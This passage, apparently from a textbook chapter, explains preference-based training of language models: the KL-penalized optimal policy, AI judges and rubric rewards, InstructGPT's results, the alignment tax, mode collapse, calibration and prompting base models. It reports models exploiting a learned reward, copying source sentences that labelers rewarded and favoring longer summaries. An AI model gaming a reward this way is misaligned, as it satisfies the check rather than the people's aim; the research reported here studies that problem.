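average R = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy affects only the divergence in the last term, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward.

When β is 1, the factors for the three summaries are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, which add up to 2.154. Dividing each product by that total gives the probabilities in the table.

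| | Reward | Reference | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Summary B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Summary C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL divergence from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

At β = 1, B is still the most likely summary even though C has twice its reward, because the reference model gave B three times the probability it gave C. Halving β to 0.5 puts C well ahead and raises the average reward by about half, but more than triples the divergence. At this β, the best policy has an adjusted reward of 1.06, compared with 0.93 for the policy in the first section and 0.85 for one that always writes C.

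Under the best policy, all three summaries have the same adjusted reward, which is 0.77 when β is 1. If one had a higher adjusted reward than the others, shifting some probability toward it would raise the average.

With β at 1, the best policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the labelers' odds. The reference model favors B over C by 3 to 1, and a reward gap of 1 means that labelers favor C over B by 2.72 to 1, so the best policy writes C about 0.91 times (2.72 / 3) as often as B. A smaller β gives the labelers' choices more weight, as if they had agreed more strongly than they did. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is also known.

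The formula only multiplies reference probabilities, so it can't make up for poor coverage by the reference model. With β at 0.5, a reward advantage of 2 multiplies an output's odds against another by about 55, which is far too little to make it likely if its reference probability is one in a million. This limit would remain even if the reinforcement learning algorithm worked perfectly.

Developers can't compute Z(x) for a real model, so PPO approaches the best policy by sampling. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

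Ziegler and colleagues tested the learned reward in a case where they knew the true one. They replaced the human labelers with a program, trained on Amazon reviews to measure how positive a text is, that always chose the most positive continuation. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, training on a learned reward worked nearly as well as training directly on the program's score. Unlike human labelers, though, the program was perfectly consistent.

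### Collecting fresh comparisons

A reward model learns from the outputs people have compared, but training changes what the policy writes. A pair of summaries drawn from the reference model includes C only 19% of the time, compared with 88% for a pair from the best policy at β = 0.5. Comparisons from the start of training therefore provide relatively little information about the outputs that matter most by the end.

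Christiano and colleagues found that when all the comparisons come from the start of training, the reward model can capture only part of a task's aim. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. In their system, the policy, the labelers and the reward model worked at the same time, each passing results to the next.

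In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues also kept collecting comparisons during reinforcement learning. They retrained the reward model 19 times during each of these runs, and paused reinforcement learning whenever the labelers fell behind. By halfway through a run, they had collected three quarters of the labels they planned to add. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy from continuous collection 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's outputs. Continuous collection made no difference for the style tasks, which needed few comparisons.

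Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless switched to large batches. They sent labelers many comparisons at once, retrained on everything collected so far, and repeated. The switch was part of an effort to improve the data, because Ziegler and colleagues' labelers had given high ratings to some summaries that the researchers considered poor. Labelers also got detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. The batches included summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the original posters and other models. The disadvantage of batches is that the comparisons lag behind the policy.

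Commercial data also tends to arrive in batches. In a typical contract Lambert describes, a data company delivers comparisons weekly for six weeks. A small contract costs about $500,000. Developers often discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Comparisons may be out of date if a team can't use them promptly, because the outputs came from a model it has already replaced.

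### How the procedure had changed by 2026

Developers still train on preferences. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning. But AI models now do much of the judging, and the judgments are no longer always comparisons.

Only the second step changes when an AI model makes the comparisons instead of people. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model reads a prompt, two answers and one or more written principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Early versions compared the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, so the preference was a next-token prediction. Developers now more often have the model write out its reasoning before it chooses. They then train a reward model on the choices, as before.

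The main attraction of using AI comparisons instead of human ones is the price. According to Lambert, a human comparison costs $1 or more in 2026, and an AI comparison costs less than one cent. At those prices, the 60,000 comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarizing would cost at least $60,000 from people and less than $600 from a model.

Lambert also describes human data as noisy but not very biased, and AI data as consistent but biased. Collecting more comparisons helps cancel out labelers' mistakes if they are unrelated, but it only reinforces the error when the same AI judge consistently overrates long answers or its own. Academic studies often find that AI comparisons work about as well as human ones, but leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Some developers send the hard cases to people and the rest to a model.

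Rubrics also change the form of the judgment. A rubric is a list of criteria for a single prompt, and an AI judge checks the answer against it. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and includes softer criteria such as clear and engaging writing.

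Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. A larger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. In one version of the method, the reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76.

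A second version, in which the judge gave one overall rating based on the whole rubric, worked better. Gunjal and colleagues tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
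| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so models trained with rubrics have an advantage on it. But in a separate experiment, rubric training also raised scores on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to training on plain ratings. The AI-written rubrics worked as well as the physicians' only when the AI had a reference answer, so expert knowledge still mattered, though it came from those answers instead of from comparisons.

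A rubric records more than a comparison does. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two rubric scores imply which answer is preferred, but a preference doesn't show which criteria either answer met. Adding up the criteria discards some of that detail. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object that very different answers can get the same reward. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, an answer that meets only the essential criterion earns 1.0 point, the same as one that meets only the important and optional criteria. Yazdani and colleagues instead estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones, a technique from educational testing. Their method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard one across four sets of questions.

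Fixed rubrics can also become outdated as the policy changes, as old comparisons do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. The method improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone.

Rubric training can be cheap on a small scale. In *Autorubric* (2026), the AI judge cost about $12 for a training run on about 320 prompts. The average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers also used those 81 prompts to choose the best checkpoint, which probably makes the gain look larger than it was.

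Many developers have also replaced PPO. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, 16 in their case, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, much as the simplest algorithm does. GRPO saves memory and computation because it needs no value network, but the policy has to generate many answers to each prompt.

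On-policy distillation, another recent method, also needs no reward model. The policy writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, assigns a probability to each token in it. Lambert gives the signal for a token as the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the policy's. This is the adjusted reward above with r set to 0, β set to 1 and the teacher as the reference model, so the policy learns only to match the teacher. Developers have used versions of this method to train Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

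Developers often train one model with several kinds of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes programs that check code and logic problems, and an AI judge that marks each point of a research report's rubric as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. For open-ended requests, a reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. The developers trained this reward model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a loss similar to the Bradley–Terry loss. They lower its scores for overlong answers to keep the policy's answers from growing longer during training.

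## What training on a learned reward achieved, and what it cost

The early case for training language models on a learned reward came largely from three OpenAI studies. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the method to change a small model's style and to produce summaries. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries and on getting better judgments from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to the requests that customers were sending to GPT-3. People strongly preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3, but it did worse on some standard tests. Later research found that such training can also make a model's outputs less varied and its probabilities less reliable.

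### Style and copying in 2019

In the style tasks, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24. One excerpt ends with three people walking up to a constable at the counter of a police station. The original GPT-2 continued with the visitors introducing themselves or asking for an officer. In all three sample continuations from the model trained for cheerfulness, a policeman smiled.

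Three labelers judged continuations of each of 1,024 excerpts. The majority preferred the model trained on only 5,000 comparisons to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vivid description. Training on four times as many comparisons made little difference.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to write cheerful stories using, as its reward, the ratings of a program that judged how positive Amazon reviews were. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time, which suggests the program's ratings were a poor substitute for asking people which stories they found cheerful.

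Summarizing gave a stranger result. The table shows how often labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 human labels to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Labelers preferred a small 2019 model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers found this figure worrying, since such a small model was very unlikely to be writing better summaries than people that often. The model mostly copied, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labelers liked summaries made of the source's first three sentences even more.

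The model began about 28% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hello" or "so". The original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned to recognize them.

One explanation Ziegler and colleagues gave for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but had said nothing about copying. When the original model copied, its summary was usually true, so training reinforced copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, while the supervised model was accurate on 8 and 19. The supervised model paraphrased more but often made mistakes, such as swapping names.

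This doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The other explanation is that labelers could work quickly by mainly checking for copying. The researchers didn't catch the problem because comparisons arrived continuously during training. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labelers 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

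Starting training from the supervised model reduced copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. Labelers still preferred the model that copied, 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news, so training had produced what they chose even though the researchers wanted something else.

### Better judgments and better summaries in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues responded to this problem by switching to large batches and keeping in closer contact with labelers. Afterward, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Each comparison was between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50% and the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019.

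The researchers also reduced the Reddit dataset to 123,169 posts and kept only those whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so that length would influence the judgments less. They collected about 65,000 comparisons and used larger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than either. The supervised model's summary of the beach post left out that this was the man's first date ever and that the couple would be cycling, while the summary from the model trained on feedback included both.

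Labelers rating summaries individually on a seven-point scale gave full marks to 45% of those from the larger feedback model and 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size. Accuracy and coherence improved too, but the largest gain was in coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information a summary contained.

Longer summaries can cover more, and the models trained on human feedback had learned to write longer ones. Controlling for length lowered the preference for these models by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model.

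The reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model detected changes of meaning much more reliably. It scored an original summary above a version with the people's roles reversed 97.2% of the time.

The models also transferred to news articles without training on news. The larger one did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long. The news results also help explain the copying seen in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, and when the researchers checked this preference, they generally agreed with it. But copying did poorly on Reddit posts. Weak reference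 summaries may therefore explain part of the earlier preference for copying on news, while the labelers' shortcut is a more likely cause on Reddit.

Automatic scores would have missed much of this improvement. ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, or chance level, on summaries from a feedback model.

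Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for almost a year. Collecting human comparisons of summaries took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a lot of the researchers' time. Optimizing too far against the learned reward also made the summaries worse.

The study lacks an important comparison because the researchers couldn't afford to have people write an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries for supervised fine-tuning. Their supervised models had learned from summaries of varying quality written by Reddit posters. The experiment therefore combines a new training objective with better human data, and carefully written examples might have closed some of the gap.

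### InstructGPT in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues moved from summaries to almost anything a user might ask. Most of their prompts came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface, and the commonest kind of request, at 46%, was to generate text such as a story. About 40 contractors provided the human data:

- For supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts.
- For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine outputs produces 36 pairwise comparisons, and ranking four produces six.
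- Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

Labelers preferred the outputs of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Much of GPT-3's disadvantage came from not being set up to follow instructions, so the researchers also gave it a prompt with worked examples, and held a competition to find the best prompt. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

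The largest InstructGPT model also beat a supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time. This is a fairer test than the one in 2020, because the supervised model had learned from answers that contractors wrote to train it. It still doesn't compare equal amounts of human work, because InstructGPT began as the supervised model and was then trained further using the rankings.

Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model hadn't simply learned the tastes of its own labelers. Labelers also preferred it to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two large public collections of language tasks, 78% and 79% of the time. Those collections contain many tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

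InstructGPT also improved on some measures other than general preference. On tasks where the answer should use only the information provided, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When prompts asked for a respectful answer, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without that request, and because InstructGPT was better at following instructions, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for toxic text.

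InstructGPT's mistakes also reflected its training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model generated several theories instead of rejecting the premise. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came from their instructions to labelers to reward humility in the model's answers.

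Training on a learned reward took little computation compared with the original training. Computation is measured here in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second.

| Training stage, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.1% |
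| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

These figures cover only the final runs and, as Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models*, leave out the cost of the human labels. But Ouyang and colleagues reported that data collection and all their training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more work on alignment was a better investment than a larger model.

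### Lower scores on other tasks

After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a situation), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax", a term for any ability that a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. They worried that a large loss would encourage people to use more capable models that hadn't had this training.

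Their remedy was to bring back next-token prediction. During reinforcement learning, they also trained the policy on text from GPT-3's original training data, so that training maximized:

average of R(x, y) + γ × average of ln π(pretraining text)

R is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before, and γ sets the weight of the prediction term. Adding this term reduced the performance losses on every benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and labelers liked the answers no less. Scores on SQuAD, DROP and translation remained somewhat below GPT-3's. The models known as InstructGPT received this mixed training, so the best-known early success of a learned reward still relied on next-token prediction during its final stage.

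A stronger KL penalty worked less well. Raising β lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored SQuAD and DROP.

Researchers still study the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the fall in a model's average score on benchmarks unrelated to the preference training. If scores on two such benchmarks go from 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.84 and 0.50, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.67 and the tax is 0.03. The average can hide a large loss on a single task, such as the one-sixth drop in the second score here.

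Recent work suggests that reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of such losses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in language models and robot-control models. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, measured on the new task. Many different policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the base model because it learns from the model's own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning uses text from other sources, which can pull the model arbitrarily far from where it started.

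*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and notes that one might expect the reverse from theory. Supervised fine-tuning penalizes a model for giving too little probability to any good output, so it should preserve a broad range of behavior, while reinforcement learning can concentrate on a few outputs. In a simplified simulation with bell-shaped distributions, reinforcement learning forgot more when the initial policy had a single peak, but less when it had several, which is probably closer to a real language model.

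These findings are about reinforcement learning in general, not just rewards learned from people, and they don't fit the InstructGPT results perfectly. If forgetting depends on divergence, a stronger KL penalty should have prevented it, but the penalty didn't fully work even when Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Supervised fine-tuning may have done some of the damage, since their policy had already been trained for 16 passes over the contractors' answers before reinforcement learning began.

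### Less varied outputs

A base model asked ten times for a story opening will usually write ten quite different ones, but preference training tends to make them more alike, an effect known as mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier finding that RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied, both for the same prompt and across prompts. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people who wrote with InstructGPT's help produced a less diverse set of essays.

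Later studies mostly agree. According to *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on preferences consistently produces less varied text than supervised fine-tuning, in vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and concepts.

Part of the reason lies in the objective. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) contains a proof that RLHF greatly overrepresents the majority when people disagree. The result follows from the earlier formula for the best policy. If a share p of labelers prefers output A to output B, and the reward model fits their choices perfectly, then under that policy:

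odds of A over B = reference odds × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

If the reference model finds both outputs equally likely, the trained policy writes A this often:

| Labelers who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1, the policy reproduces the split in labelers' preferences, but at 0.1 it almost always gives the response that 60% of them prefer. A policy trained with a low β will also settle on one of two synonyms and rarely use the other, even if labelers like them almost equally. DPO has the same optimal policy, so removing the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

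Labelers' tastes add to the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports that people favor answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. Even a reward model that captured human preferences perfectly would therefore favor conventional text, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove this bias.

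Reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's outputs even without human judgments. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyzes training that rewards correct solutions. In its theoretical model, a correct solution gains probability in proportion to how likely it was at the start. If one correct method begins at 30% and another at 3%, the common method gains ten times as many percentage points. The rarer method is also less likely to gain any probability.

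*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. Outputs that a policy samples more often receive more reinforcement, which makes them more common still. Developers usually respond by applying a strong KL penalty, stopping early or sampling more randomly, but collapse can persist even when they tune these carefully. The proposed correction divides the reward by the output's probability, so an output no longer benefits just from being common.

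Collapse isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and dataset, outputs can also be more varied than the text they should resemble. When collapse does happen, it does little harm to someone who wants one good summary. It matters more to someone looking for new ideas or sampling many attempts at a hard problem, and to people whose preferences are in the minority.

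### Poorer calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. Base models are fairly well calibrated because next-token training rewards accurate probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI, among others, with finding that later training significantly worsens calibration.

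*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. For example, suppose a well-calibrated base model gives 1912 a 70% chance of being the correct year and 1913 a 30% chance. If it samples its answers, it writes 1912 in 70% of cases and is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A policy trained only to be right should always write 1912. Its accuracy rises to 70%, but the probability it gives to 1912 is now close to 100%, which reflects the policy's choice of answer rather than the strength of the evidence. This kind of overconfidence is therefore closely related to the loss of variety.

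*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the chat version, which had gone through RLHF. The base model was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, so combining several paraphrases did little to improve its calibration. The chat model's answers depended more on how the question was worded.

Developers can ask a trained model to state its confidence in words instead of reading it from the token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that these statements are better calibrated in instruction-tuned models but still tend toward overconfidence, possibly because the models imitate how people express certainty. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are also significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the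 same answer presented as the user's.

Human feedback is only one source of overconfidence. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Rewards based on correctness alone have a similar effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested several rewards on three small Qwen and Gemma models. The reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence.

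Rewards based on the Brier score gave good calibration. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% confidence and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the honest figure earns a better reward.

Preference training can also improve calibration if the preferences are about confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes using DPO to train a model on pairs of answers that make the same claims with different degrees of confidence. The preferred answer is less confident in the wrong claims and more confident in the correct ones. The claims are kept the same because differences in content would make it harder for the model to learn from the differences in confidence. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment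 Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead uses the original pretrained model to correct the confidence of the post-trained one.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

The largest developers publish short summaries of their training data for the European Union. In a July summary for Gemini, Google (2026) lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data as used after pretraining. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the same three kinds for an earlier model.

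Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows that the company uses preference data for images as well as text. Anthropic may also train on a conversation if a user gives feedback on it, for example with the thumbs-up button. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 listed "preference selection" first among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models. The stated aim of training after pretraining is an assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution, which the company has published, so Anthropic combines people's choices with a written description of the behavior it wants.

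OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, text generated by OpenAI's earlier models, and examples of real-world knowledge work created with experienced professionals, but it doesn't mention human comparisons. This is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them, because the form mainly covers where data came from, not how it was used in training. Neither OpenAI's summary nor Anthropic's gives the number of human judgments. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and lists improvements ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of outputs during reinforcement learning. Such grades can come from people, AI judges or programs.

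## The view that prediction is enough if the model is conditioned well

People have written many good answers, so a good predictor of human writing must give good answers some probability. On this view, developers can get good answers without reinforcement learning, either by conditioning the model, which means giving it a context in which a good answer is likely to come next, or by changing what it learns to predict.

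Two facts from earlier sections support this view. The best policy under a KL penalty only reweights outputs that the reference model could already produce, and InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of the compute that GPT-3's pretraining did. If so little additional training can turn a text predictor into an assistant, pretraining probably supplies most of what the assistant needs.

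### Asking a base model for a good answer

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They got a good assistant by fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They took the answers that the chat version of Llama 2 gave to 1,000 requests and checked how the base version ranked each token, given the request and the answer so far. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

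These percentages count every token equally, which is also a weakness of the next-token loss. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and one of them could determine whether the model helps or refuses. The base model was also given the chat model's opening words, but this is consistent with the case for prediction because a prompt can supply an opening too.

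Lin and colleagues then wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example requests with carefully styled answers. On their own set of 1,000 requests, base models with this prompt matched or beat some tuned versions, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a question and a follow-up on a scale of 1 to 10.

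| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, base with URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The URIAL prompt did about as well as tuning only on the two older open models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It does poorly on follow-up questions partly because each of its examples ends after one answer. Two-turn examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, but the tuned version scored 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

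Some of URIAL's success didn't come from the examples. With no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL, as long as it always chose the most probable token and had a mild penalty for repetition. The example answers worked about as well without their questions, but pairing them with the wrong questions lowered the score to 5.04.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the tuned models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is itself next-token prediction. Zhao and colleagues used the same high-quality examples either in the prompt or for supervised fine-tuning. First answers were almost equally good, but fine-tuning produced clearly better second answers. InstructGPT's comparison of the final model with the supervised one is a fairer test of the extra training, and labelers preferred the final model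 about 73% of the time.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to bring out an ability, using the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score on a task such as translation or mathematical reasoning. Programs of a few kilobytes could sometimes adapt a pretrained model well, but strong performance often required megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. So pretraining had made the ability available, but often not through any prompt a person would write.

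Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped the internal states that represent a text between base and post-trained models. Swaps from the middle of the network onward did not change the models' judgments about the text, as the hypothesis predicts. But in some models, post-training reduced the information available where the model gives its answer, so it had changed more than the format.

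For some purposes, such as simulating people, the base model is better. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predicted people's behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and that the gap grew over successive generations of Qwen models. Prediction is less suited to a task like summarization, because someone who asks for a summary usually wants one that is better than typical.

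### Sampling more probable answers

Better sampling can also draw more out of a base model. Ordinary sampling sometimes picks an improbable token, and one slip can ruin a long calculation. Developers often respond by lowering the temperature, which raises the probability of each possible next token to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead apply the power to whole answers:

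p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α

The sum runs over all possible answers y′. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first opening leads to one answer with a probability of 0.4, and the second leads to three answers with a probability of 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling chooses the first opening 40% of the time. With α at 2, low-temperature sampling weights the two openings by 0.4² and 0.6², so it chooses the first 31% of the time. Power sampling accounts for the probability of each complete answer, so it weights the openings by 0.4² and 3 × 0.2² and chooses the first 57% of the time.

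Nobody can compute the sum for a real model, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the answer so far and rewrites everything after it. It keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favors text to which the base model assigns high probability. It does this ten times before starting the next block. Generating a typical math answer this way takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

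They compared the method with GRPO, which they used to train the same models on math problems with checkable answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Competition math (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 5.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 8.6% |
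| GRPO on math problems | 74.0% | 56.1% | 7.6% |

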